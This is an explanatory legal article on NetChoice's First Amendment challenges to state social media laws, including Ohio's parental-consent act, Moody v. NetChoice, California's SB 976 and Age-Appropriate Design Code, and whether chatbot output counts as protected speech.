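# NetChoice's First Amendment lawsuits and what they mean for challenges to state AI laws

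## How NetChoice challenges a state law before it takes effect

NetChoice is a US trade association of online businesses, best known for suing states over laws that regulate the internet. It usually sues shortly before a law takes effect, and it usually argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Its suits have produced much of the recent case law on how far a state may regulate social media, and AI companies now make many of the same arguments against state AI laws.

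*NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (Clay, Batchelder and Ritz, 2026), the federal appeals decision on Ohio's social media law, lists Google, Meta, Amazon, Snap, TikTok, Pinterest and X among NetChoice's members, along with companies that have little to do with social media, such as Airbnb, PayPal and Waymo. The group runs its cases through an in-house litigation center, whose aim, according to NetChoice's *Litigation Center* page, is "Fighting for Free Speech & Free Enterprise in the Courts". The free enterprise cases include suits, announced on the same page, against two Illinois taxes, one on social media users and one on digital advertising. Most of the disputes discussed below concern speech, especially laws that require age checks or a parent's consent. NetChoice also sues over warning labels, and *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced the most recent of these suits on November 13.

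### The steps of a suit

A trade association must first show that it has associational standing, which lets it sue on behalf of its members. It has standing if its members could have sued on their own, the suit fits the association's purpose, and neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part. States rarely succeed in contesting this, and Ohio did not try. It is less clear whether NetChoice may also invoke the rights of its members' users, many of them children. That takes third-party standing, which normally requires a close relationship with the users and some obstacle that keeps them from suing for themselves.

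NetChoice then sues the official who would enforce the law, normally the state attorney general, before the law takes effect. A company that waited would have to comply or risk penalties. In Ohio, the penalties can reach $1,000 a day for the first 60 days, $5,000 a day for the next 30 and $10,000 a day after that, so a site could owe up to $210,000 by day 90.

NetChoice usually brings a facial challenge, which means it claims the law is invalid in general. An as-applied challenge would attack the law only as applied to a particular company or activity. A facial win has a broader effect, but since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the plaintiff has had to account for the law's full range of applications, including the lawful ones.

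With the complaint comes a motion for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the case is being decided. The Supreme Court gave the four requirements in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show:

- that it is likely to win the case;
- that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- that the balance of hardships favors it;
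- that an injunction serves the public interest.

In speech cases, showing that a law likely violates the First Amendment tends to establish irreparable harm as well. NetChoice's *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2026), filed in the Ohio case, relies on the Supreme Court's statement that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable injury. But a strong speech claim does not guarantee an order blocking the law. In August 2025 the Supreme Court refused to stop Mississippi from enforcing its age-check and parental-consent law during the litigation. Kavanaugh (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Lynn Fitch*, agreed with the refusal because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) reports that he still thought the law likely unconstitutional and that no justice dissented.

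The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction without waiting for a final judgment. It can also ask the appeals court for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal. Mississippi used a stay to put its law into effect. A case can therefore move between lower and higher courts for years without a final decision on whether the law is valid.

### What the court weighs

How strictly the court examines the law depends mostly on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it treats speech differently because of its topic, idea or message. A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, meaning that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. Courts apply a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, to content-neutral laws and much commercial speech. It requires a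 substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law. States often argue for rational basis review, which is weaker still, on the theory that they are regulating contracts or product design rather than speech.

NetChoice and its frequent co-plaintiff, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), plead other claims beside the First Amendment, and these would achieve different things:

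- **Vagueness.** A law is unconstitutionally vague if it does not say clearly what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. A win voids the unclear provision. The legislature can rewrite it.
- **Section 230.** This federal statute bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of content that other people supply. It would displace state rules that make platforms answer for users' posts, while leaving rules on the platform's own conduct alone.
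- **COPPA.** The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before sites directed to children under 13 collect their personal information. It overrides inconsistent state rules on the same subject, so a win would remove those rules and little else.
- **The Commerce Clause.** The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts read it as a limit on state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden that trade. A win would stop the state but leave Congress free to pass the same rule.

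NetChoice leads with its First Amendment claim in large part because it is the only claim that, if it succeeds, would prevent both the states and Congress from imposing the rule.

### Ohio, from restraining order to reversal

Ohio's Parental Notification by Social Media Operators Act has been through nearly every stage of such a challenge. The governor signed it on July 4, 2023, and it was due to take effect on January 15, 2024. Its coverage definition, which determines the businesses that must obey the law, includes sites where users can interact socially, build a profile, list their connections and post content, if the site targets children under 16 or its operator can reasonably expect them to use it. The Act lists eleven factors for judging this, including subject matter, music and the presence of celebrities who appeal to children. It exempts sites where users only review products or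 comment on stories from "established and widely recognized" news outlets. The operator of a covered site must get a parent's verifiable consent before making a contract with a child, which in practice means before the child opens an account, and must otherwise refuse access.

NetChoice sued on January 5, 2024, ten days before the Act was due to take effect. Federal district judge Algenon Marbley granted a temporary restraining order, which is a short emergency block on enforcement, and then a preliminary injunction, according to Clay and colleagues. The two sides agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which parties collect documents and testimony from each other, and asked for judgment largely on the evidence they had already filed. On April 16, 2025, Marbley ruled for NetChoice and permanently enjoined the whole Act. He found it content-based, insufficiently tailored and vague, and held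 that it raised the same First Amendment problem for every site it covered.

On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed in a 2–1 decision. The two judges in the majority agreed on little beyond the result.

Judge Clay accepted most of NetChoice's argument. He agreed that choosing what appears in a user's feed is protected expression, that the Act burdens it, and that the Act is content-based, both because it disfavors material that appeals to children and because it favors news. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, but found that the Act satisfied it. NetChoice had relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Clay distinguished *Brown* because Ohio's law does not restrict which ideas reach a child, and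 because Ohio had better evidence of harm than California had, including a Surgeon General's advisory that links heavy social media use to depression and poor sleep. He reasoned that the harm comes from unsupervised use, so requiring a parent's consent directly addresses it.

Judge Batchelder did not decide that question. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, and in Batchelder's view it had not supplied enough facts about the covered sites to show how the Act would work across all its applications. Skipping discovery had saved time in the district court, but the lack of evidence lost NetChoice her vote on appeal.

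The two judges did agree that NetChoice could not assert the rights of children. Its members profit from children's attention and hold them to one-sided terms of service, so the members' interests conflict with the children's. Both judges also rejected the vagueness claim, but for different reasons. Clay conceded that the coverage definition might be unclear for some sites, but not for one like Goodreads, which openly hosts discussion among teenagers.

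In dissent, Judge Ritz would have let NetChoice assert young users' rights, as the Supreme Court has let booksellers and a beer seller do for their customers, because a seller that wants to keep its customers is a good advocate for their right to buy. Ritz also thought the Act plainly failed strict scrutiny. It requires parents to consent once but not to supervise afterward, which does nothing about lost sleep or bullying. The methods of consent, such as calling a toll-free number, do not prove that the caller is the parent. Ohio could also have banned just the contract terms it objected to.

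NetChoice lost even though two of the three judges held that strict scrutiny applied and two thought the record was good enough to decide the case. Only one judge found that the Act satisfies the First Amendment. The decision is therefore weak precedent on whether a state may require parental consent, though it is firm on who may assert children's rights.

The full court declined to rehear the case in early August, as MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026) reported. On August 17, the judges granted NetChoice's request to put their ruling on hold while it petitioned the Supreme Court. The Sixth Circuit's order in *NetChoice, LLC v. David Anthony Yost* (2026) lasts until the Supreme Court disposes of the case, but it lapses if NetChoice does not file its petition within ninety days of the final judgment. On October 23, MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026)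 still described the petition as upcoming.

### Results in other states

NetChoice lost twice more in October 2026, both times in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Florida's H.B. 3 bars children under 14 from social media with addictive features. The court held that the law does not regulate the content that sites host and so does not violate the First Amendment, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports that the judges threw out the preliminary injunction.

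The Georgia ruling is narrower. That state's law requires age checks for all users and a parent's consent for those under 16. In the opinion, reproduced in Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026), Judge Kevin Newsom faulted NetChoice for not providing even a full list of its members that the law covers. The court found that NetChoice had not given it the material to decide whether the law is constitutional. It also rejected the district judge's vagueness ruling, because the judge had raised that point without NetChoice pleading it. It rejected the Section 230 claim because a limit on targeting ads at minors governs what platforms themselves do.

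NetChoice has done better in other states. MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) reported that an appeals court had revived its effort to block Tennessee's consent requirement for everyone under 18. In Nebraska, a judge blocked most of the challenged rules but left in place one on parents' monitoring of messages, and NetChoice appealed the decision on that rule, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026).

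| State | Date | Latest ruling or step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2024 | District court grants preliminary injunction; Tenth Circuit heard the appeal in November 2025 | NetChoice |
| Arkansas | March 31, 2025 | District court permanently enjoins the law; appeal pending in August 2026 | NetChoice |
| Mississippi | August 14, 2025 | Supreme Court lets the state enforce the law during the case; Fifth Circuit heard the appeal in February 2026 | Kavanaugh, NetChoice |
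| Virginia | February 27, 2026 | District court blocks the law; appeal pending in August 2026 | NetChoice |
| Nebraska | July 2026 | NetChoice appeals the part of the law that a June ruling left enforceable | MediaPost |
| Texas | July 24, 2026 | Fifth Circuit affirms a ruling against the state in a case under CCIA's name, on other grounds | NetChoice |
| Tennessee | Late August 2026 | Appeals court revives the effort to block the law | MediaPost |
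| Florida | October 2026 | Eleventh Circuit throws out preliminary injunction; the state may enforce | Law360 |
| Georgia | October 15, 2026 | Eleventh Circuit rules for the state on a thin record | Reason |

By September 2024, NetChoice had brought ten suits and won nine temporary injunctions. In 2025, by its own count, it filed ten new cases and won four permanent injunctions (NetChoice, 2025). As late as July 2026, Calvert (2026) called the Ohio loss "an unusual setback" in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*. That description has not fit since October. NetChoice still wins most of these cases before district judges, but appeals courts have been undoing those wins. Many of its remaining injunctions are on appeal, so a tally of injunctions now overstates how secure they are.

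The Supreme Court could settle the disagreement, but as of late October 2026 NetChoice was still preparing to bring the Ohio case there and had not yet filed a petition. The Court's refusal to intervene in Mississippi did not decide whether that state's law is valid.

### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

The Supreme Court made these suits harder in June 2025, when its decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. Challengers had long relied on rulings such as *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), which applied strict scrutiny to similar laws because they burden adults who want lawful material. The Court instead applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that a state may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that the burden on adults is incidental because age checks are an ordinary way to do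 this.

A standard objection to social media laws is now weaker. FIRE, a free-speech group that supported NetChoice in Ohio, objects on its *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* page that a consent rule for children requires everyone, including adults, to prove their age. Before 2025, that burden was a strong argument by itself, but a state can now answer that the Supreme Court has accepted it in at least one setting.

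How far the answer reaches is disputed. Minors have no right to see pornography, but they do have a right to most of what appears on social media, so the reasoning does not carry over directly. Clay and Ritz both applied strict scrutiny to Ohio's law a year after the decision, and NetChoice quotes the same decision to argue that strict scrutiny is nearly always fatal to a law. Masnick and Gellis are more pessimistic in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt. They had warned that age checks would spread beyond pornography, and they see the Ohio ruling as proof. The ruling is doubtful evidence of that trend, given how the judges reasoned. Better evidence came in July 2026, when the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law that stops minors from downloading apps without a parent's consent, as Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand* reported. Groups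 other than NetChoice brought that challenge, and it too was an emergency request.

### Lawful speech or immunity from regulation

NetChoice describes its cases as a defense of access to lawful speech. When the Sixth Circuit held back its Ohio ruling, Paul Taske, director of NetChoice's litigation center, said in a statement that Ohio would deny minors such speech without "a government-mandated permission slip". This view has independent support. Civil-liberties groups filed briefs on NetChoice's side in Ohio, and district judges in many states have found likely or actual First Amendment violations. Justice Kavanaugh has provisionally found the same.

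The other reading is that the companies want to escape regulation and the First Amendment is the most convenient way to do it. Andy Wilson, by then Ohio's attorney general, welcomed the June ruling in *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026) as a decision that parents, "not social media companies", should have a say in what children see. Clay went further and presumed that NetChoice would favor the broadest free-speech right even if that right harmed children. Batchelder's vote made this suspicion about NetChoice's motives a legal reason to keep it from arguing on children's behalf.

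The two readings are easier to reconcile than either side suggests, because a company can have a selfish reason to bring a sound claim. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Amicus Brief* page describes a brief in *Moody* that urged the Supreme Court not to grant the industry full immunity from regulation, but also argued that the Texas and Florida content-moderation laws violated the First Amendment. Judges have now split over how the profit motive affects whether NetChoice may speak for children, but that motive is irrelevant to whether Ohio could have protected them with a narrower law.

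## Moody v. NetChoice: the right to curate speech and the burden of a facial challenge

In 2021 Florida and Texas each passed a law to stop large platforms from suppressing users' posts, and NetChoice and CCIA sued to block both. The Supreme Court decided the Florida case, *Moody v. NetChoice*, and the Texas case, *NetChoice v. Paxton*, together on July 1, 2024. The decision strongly supported NetChoice's claim that choosing and arranging other people's posts is speech. It also made facial challenges, the kind NetChoice usually brings, much harder to win.

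### What the two laws required

Florida's S.B. 7072 covers platforms, including search engines, that have more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. It limits their power to delete, label or demote posts because of their content or source. For example, a platform may not demote posts by or about political candidates, or act against a news organization because of what it published. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) adds that platforms may change their rules for users only once every 30 days. When a platform removes or alters a post, it must send the user a thorough explanation within seven days.

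Texas's H.B. 20 covers social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users. It exempts email providers and sites that mainly publish news, sports or entertainment of their own choosing. A covered platform may not remove, demote or otherwise disfavor a post because of its viewpoint. The state's solicitor general told the justices that a platform could take down every post about Al-Qaeda but could not take down only the posts that support it. Platforms must also explain each removal and rule on appeals within 14 days.

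District judges blocked both laws before the appeals courts split in 2022. The Eleventh Circuit held that a platform exercises editorial discretion when it removes or demotes a post, and that Florida had no legitimate interest in correcting the balance of private speech. The Fifth Circuit held that content moderation is not speech, and that even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. The courts also disagreed about requiring platforms to explain their moderation decisions, although both applied the lenient *Zauderer* test for factual commercial disclosures. The Eleventh Circuit thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would discourage platforms from moderating, while the Fifth thought platforms could expand the complaint systems they already had.

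### What the Supreme Court held, and what it added

All nine justices agreed to vacate both appeals rulings because no court had done the analysis that a facial challenge requires. NetChoice had challenged each law as a whole, but the parties and the lower courts had discussed only how the laws applied to Facebook's News Feed, YouTube's homepage and similar products. The justices sent both cases back without upholding or striking down either law. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit returned the Texas case to the trial court to develop the missing facts.

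Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion for the US Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) went on to correct the Fifth Circuit's mistakes so that it would not repeat them. Kagan relied on earlier cases about people who compile the speech of others. The Court had held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to criticism, that California could not make a utility put an advocacy group's material in its billing envelopes, and that Massachusetts could not make parade organizers admit a group whose message they did not want. But it had allowed the government to make a shopping mall admit people handing out leaflets and law schools admit military recruiters, because neither host was expressing anything of its own.

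Kagan treated the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube like the newspaper and the parade in earlier cases. Both companies publish detailed rules on what they disfavor, such as hate speech and false claims about vaccines, and enforce them on a large scale. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter of 2021. The platforms accept most of what users submit, but this made no difference because the parade organizers had also turned away very few groups. Texas wanted to change the mix of views on these feeds, and Kagan wrote that this interest could not justify the law even under intermediate scrutiny.

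Only five justices joined the part of the opinion that applies these principles to the Texas law. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, called that discussion nonbinding, and Justice Jackson thought it premature. Lower courts have taken the discussion seriously anyway, but they disagree about how much it covers.

### The two steps of a facial challenge

Outside speech cases, a facial challenge normally fails if the law has any valid application. The First Amendment standard is easier to meet. A court may strike down the whole law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. *Moody* sets out how to make that comparison.

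The court first determines which activities and which actors the law covers. At argument, the justices had asked about services far removed from a news feed. They asked whether the laws governed Facebook's direct messages or event pages, and whether they affected how Gmail filters email, how Etsy displays customer reviews, how Venmo handles payments between friends, or how Uber runs. The lawyers could not say, and Texas's solicitor general did not know whether his state's law covered anything beyond Facebook and YouTube.

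The court must then decide which of these applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the rest. For each service, it must ask whether the moderation rules intrude on editorial discretion. A company that curates a feed is probably engaged in expression, while one that delivers private messages may not be. The court must also ask whether the duty to explain unduly burdens speech on each service.

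The majority did not say how to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones. It said the big feeds might be the main thing these laws regulate and might deserve corresponding weight, but it left that question to the lower courts. Counting services could produce a different result from counting users or posts. It is clearer that the challenger bears the burden of proof, and it now has to supply evidence about companies that are not in the case and may compete with its members. Judge Batchelder relied on this requirement when she voted against NetChoice in the Ohio case.

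### Which algorithms express something

In a footnote, Kagan also wrote that the majority was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, giving them what they seem to want without regard to any independent content standards. Facebook's and YouTube's feeds were not in this category because the companies' written standards affect what appears. But Kagan acknowledged that their rankings depend mostly on each user's interests and past activity, and the Court did not decide whether a state may regulate that part of the ranking separately.

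Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in full, explored the problem in a concurrence. If people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find and delete them, the First Amendment protects that decision even if no person reviews the deletions, because the algorithm is carrying out a human choice. Barrett was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether any human being has chosen to exclude a particular view when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool uses a large language model to determine what counts as hateful. She left that question open, and suggested that technology may weaken the link between a moderation decision and the people whose rights are at stake.

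Alito raised a related doubt about whether an AI model's decision can be described as the company's own message, since the researchers who build these models often do not understand why they decide as they do. In a more general concurrence, Jackson wanted courts to look closely at how a regulated activity actually functions, as well as at which companies the law covers.

### The test applied to California's SB 976

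An early Ninth Circuit case applying *Moody* concerned California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976). The Act bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without parental consent. It defines these as feeds that select or rank other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. The Act also sets defaults for minors' accounts, which parents can change. NetChoice challenged the law both on its face and as applied to its members. On September 9, 2025, a unanimous panel rejected most of the challenge in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson.

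The facial challenge to the feed rule failed at both steps. Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, noted that NetChoice has dozens of members but named only six platforms that it thought the Act covered, and gave detailed evidence about three. The court could not tell whether the Act reached ESPN.com, chess.com or Airbnb, or whether the feeds on such sites are expressive. Nelson conceded that current doctrine might make the required showing unrealistic, but still required NetChoice to make it.

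However, Nelson ruled against a provision that, by default, barred platforms from showing minors how many likes or other reactions a post had received. Every covered site had the same duty, so he saw no need for evidence about each one. He found the rule content-based because a platform could show a post, and presumably mention that people had reacted to it, but could not give the number. The rule failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families instead.

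The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, also titled *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, finds these two results inconsistent. The provision covered likes "or other forms of feedback", and the panel never asked what else that included. A view count on YouTube and a written comment on Reddit might deserve different treatment. The Law Review comment warns that legislators could respond by writing vaguer laws. If California had written only "feedback", NetChoice might have had to produce the exhaustive record that it lacked for feeds. The criticism of the panel's method is persuasive, but a stricter reading of *Moody* could make almost any broadly worded internet law immune from facial challenge, including one that is unconstitutional in most of its uses.

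### Why the companies had to sue for themselves

Justice Barrett had recommended as-applied challenges, which avoid the problem of unknown websites. But NetChoice lacked associational standing to bring one against the feed rule, because its members would have had to take part individually. Judge Nelson reasoned that some algorithms promote a platform's own message while others only reflect users' preferences, and that a court cannot tell where a feed falls between the two without learning how it works. The trial judge had therefore acted reasonably in requiring the members to take part.

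The limit does not bar every as-applied claim NetChoice brings. The same panel decided its claims on like counts and private accounts because those did not depend on the design of each member's product. The limit matters most for laws about algorithms, where the dispute is usually about design. NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel had narrowed *Moody* without offering a workable test in its place. The panel's ruling still governed the case a year later.

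Meta, TikTok, and Google with its subsidiary YouTube filed three separate suits on November 13, 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025) reported. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) cites the standing ruling as its reason for suing. The companies now had to describe their ranking systems in sworn statements, which they had largely not needed to do when a trade association sued for them.

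On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila, who had also heard NetChoice's case, refused to block the feed rule despite that evidence. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), he divided each company's system into two stages. First, the company applies its community standards to remove or demote material it considers harmful. SB 976 does not affect this stage. The system then ranks what remains. At Meta, models estimate the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and the system combines these estimates into a single score.

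Davila accepted that the standards express moral judgments but found none in the ranking. Showing a user cat videos, for example, does not reflect executives' approval of cats. The companies argued that their feeds convey the message that users will find the content interesting. Davila replied that the companies let the algorithm decide what is interesting, so the feed reflects the user. Perhaps with Barrett's concurrence in mind, the companies also pointed to the employees who design the systems and set their goals. He answered that human involvement cannot make an unexpressive message expressive.

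The order has weak points. Davila drew several of his main propositions from Alito's concurrence, which only three justices supported, and the majority had said that a compilation can be protected without a narrow, easily stated message. In Ohio, Judge Clay had recently treated the choice of what appears in a feed as protected expression. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) calls the order a blow to platforms and to minors who want an efficient way to find lawful content. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that filed a brief supporting California, welcomed the order. EPIC (2026) describes features that maximize engagement as a business choice made without regard to content.

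Davila stressed that further evidence could change the result. Later in August he also declined to block the rule during the companies' appeal, because they had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California filed its arguments in the Ninth Circuit on October 6, as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported. Every ruling so far on SB 976 is preliminary:

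| SB 976 provision | Latest ruling or step |
|---|---|
| Parental consent for personalized feeds | District judge refused to block it in August 2026; appeal pending in October |
| Like counts hidden by default | Ninth Circuit ordered an injunction in September 2025 |
| Private accounts by default | Ninth Circuit refused to block it in September 2025 |
| Limits on notifications at night and during school | District judge blocked them in December 2024; the state did not appeal |
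| Annual reports on minors' use | District judge blocked them in December 2024; the state did not appeal |
| Age checks | Ninth Circuit found the challenge premature; the duty begins on January 1, 2027 |

### From curated feeds to AI output

*Moody* does not settle whether a chatbot's output is speech or, if it is, whose speech it is, because a chatbot composes new text rather than arranging posts that people wrote, as a feed does.

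A federal court in Florida faced the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots say. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, which the Sixth Circuit later did not let NetChoice do for children in Ohio. But she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to protected media such as video games, and Conway wanted to know what makes a language model's words expressive in the same way.

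Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects AI output. She deferred the question to a later stage, which the case never reached because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case does not bind other courts, so *Garcia* shows mainly that an AI company cannot assume a court will find its output protected.

The argument for protecting chatbot output can start from Barrett's example of the deletion algorithm. A developer may decide that its model should not praise terrorist groups and train it accordingly. That decision resembles a platform's decision to write community standards, even though nobody reviews each answer. Users also have an interest, because if chatbot output were not speech at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor, and people who wanted to read the criticism would have little basis for objecting.

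The doubts come from the rest of Barrett's concurrence and from the arguments that succeeded in California. A developer sets general goals and some firm limits but has no view on most of the individual answers its model gives. In Davila's terms, the model fills in the blank. EPIC argued in the California case that ranking systems evaluate users and select content without regard to its meaning. That reasoning would also count against protection for a chatbot feature designed to keep a lonely user talking, whatever the topic.

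Davila's reasoning applies only partly to chatbots, however. He described ranking as number-crunching detached from any understanding of the content, but a language model's answer depends on the content of the question and the conversation. He also rejected the claim that SB 976 keeps information from minors, because they can still search for any post the feed would have shown them. If a law prevents a chatbot from giving an answer, the user may not be able to find that answer anywhere else.

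## Compelled reports, warning labels and vague duties: the California design code case

NetChoice's other main argument concerns compelled speech, meaning speech the government requires a person or company to make. NetChoice has pressed it furthest against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, in a case that shares the name *NetChoice v. Bonta* with the SB 976 case. Since 2022 the case has produced two injunctions against the whole Act and two appeals rulings that narrowed them, all preliminary.

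### What the Act requires

The legislature passed the Act unanimously in 2022. It applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size whose online services are "likely to be accessed by children", which means anyone under 18. Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit, who wrote both appeals rulings, sets out its duties in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). The lawsuit has centered on these:

- **Risk reports.** Before offering a new service that children are likely to use, a business must write a Data Protection Impact Assessment. It must address eight questions, such as whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, and whether its algorithms could harm them. The business must then make a timed plan to reduce the risks it finds, and give the attorney general the report on request.
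- **Age estimation.** A business must estimate the ages of child users, or else give every user the privacy protections meant for children.
- **Data use.** A business may not use a child's personal information in a way it has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The Act also restricts profiling children, collecting data that the service does not need and reusing data for new purposes. A business can avoid most of these limits by showing a compelling reason why the practice is in "the best interests of children".
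- **Dark patterns.** These are interfaces that substantially impair a user's ability to choose. Design scholars who filed a brief gave autoplay and infinite scrolling as possible examples. A business may not use dark patterns to get children to give up extra data or privacy, or to do anything it has reason to know is materially detrimental to them.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties run up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting a million children could in theory cost $2.5 billion. Businesses that had substantially complied with the risk-report duty would get written notice of any violation and 90 days to fix it before the state could sue.

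### The first injunction and the fall of the risk reports

NetChoice sued in December 2022, and on September 18, 2023, federal district judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Act. She reasoned that limits on collecting and using information restrict speech, and that requiring risk reports forces companies to express opinions. She assumed that only the milder test for commercial speech applied, and found that every provision NetChoice had challenged would probably fail even that test. She blocked the unchallenged provisions too, mainly because the 90-day grace period could not work without the risk reports.

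The Ninth Circuit lifted most of this injunction on August 16, 2024, six weeks after *Moody*. Freeman had considered how the Act might affect social media companies but not the other businesses it covers. The panel left the injunction in place only for the risk-report duty and the provisions that refer to it, including the grace period.

The court could, however, judge the duty to write risk reports without evidence about each kind of business, because that duty raises the same First Amendment problem for every covered business. Even a company that concludes its service poses no risk, and leaves the subject out of its report, must first ask whether children might see something harmful on the service.

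Smith found that the duty compels speech, because a company has to give the state its opinion of what harms children. He also found that it makes companies censors for the state, because they must then reduce children's exposure to that material. California replied that the duty concerns data management and has nothing to do with content, but its own example undermined that argument. In that example, a student researches eating disorders for a school project, and the service uses that data to show the student more on the subject. The company cannot tell whether this is a risk without deciding which material about eating disorders is harmful.

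California also stressed that the reports were confidential, but the First Amendment can apply to statements that only the government will read. Smith applied strict scrutiny and named less restrictive measures, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, educating families and enforcing existing criminal laws. He did not decide whether the state could require a narrower report, such as one on features that prolong use or on the collection of sensitive data.

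NetChoice called the decision a victory for free expression. The panel accepted its argument about compelled speech but lifted most of the injunction that NetChoice was defending.

### When a state may require a disclosure

States often require businesses to disclose information, and most such rules are lawful. How strictly a court examines a disclosure rule depends first on whether the required speech is commercial. Speech that only proposes a transaction is the clearest example of commercial speech. In closer cases, courts consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

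Courts apply the lenient *Zauderer* test when the required speech is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial. The test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a rule requiring lawyers to disclose certain facts about their fees in advertisements. The disclosure need only be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. For other commercial speech, courts apply intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires the rule to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Required speech that is not commercial normally gets strict scrutiny.

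The 2024 panel did not apply the *Zauderer* test to the risk reports because it did not consider them commercial speech. The reports are not advertisements, they cover other people's posts as well as the company's own product, and companies have no clear economic reason to write them. An opinion on which content harms children is also not purely factual or uncontroversial. The Act separately requires every covered business to explain its privacy terms in language that children can understand. The panel lifted the block on that duty because, although it also compels speech, much of what it requires is probably factual.

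The decision worried people who work with ordinary privacy assessments. Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) counted 18 state consumer privacy laws that require them for high-risk uses of data. Smith called the concern misguided and contrasted the Act with a California regulation that requires large data companies to disclose figures such as the number of deletion requests they receive. The comparison is weak because assessing a privacy risk, unlike counting requests, takes judgment. More usefully, he said a state might be able to make businesses measure other risks. He objected to the report the Act required because it dealt with the risk that children would see disfavored speech.

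### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

Less than three weeks later, Smith took the same approach to content moderation reports in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). X's owner, rather than NetChoice, had sued over California's AB 587. The law required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how many posts they had flagged in each category. Omissions could cost $15,000 per violation per day.

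A district judge had applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, reasoning that companies only had to describe their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Whether a company treats a post about election fraud as misinformation is a political judgment, and Smith did not think that writing this judgment into a policy made it commercial speech. Otherwise, he argued, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations on the ground that customers might want to know. California did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny.

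The panel said the Texas and Florida laws in *Moody* were different because they required platforms to explain their moderation in general without naming controversial categories. A general duty to publish moderation rules may therefore still qualify for the lenient test. The distinction between reporting facts and giving opinions also matters in the challenge to California's AI training-data law.

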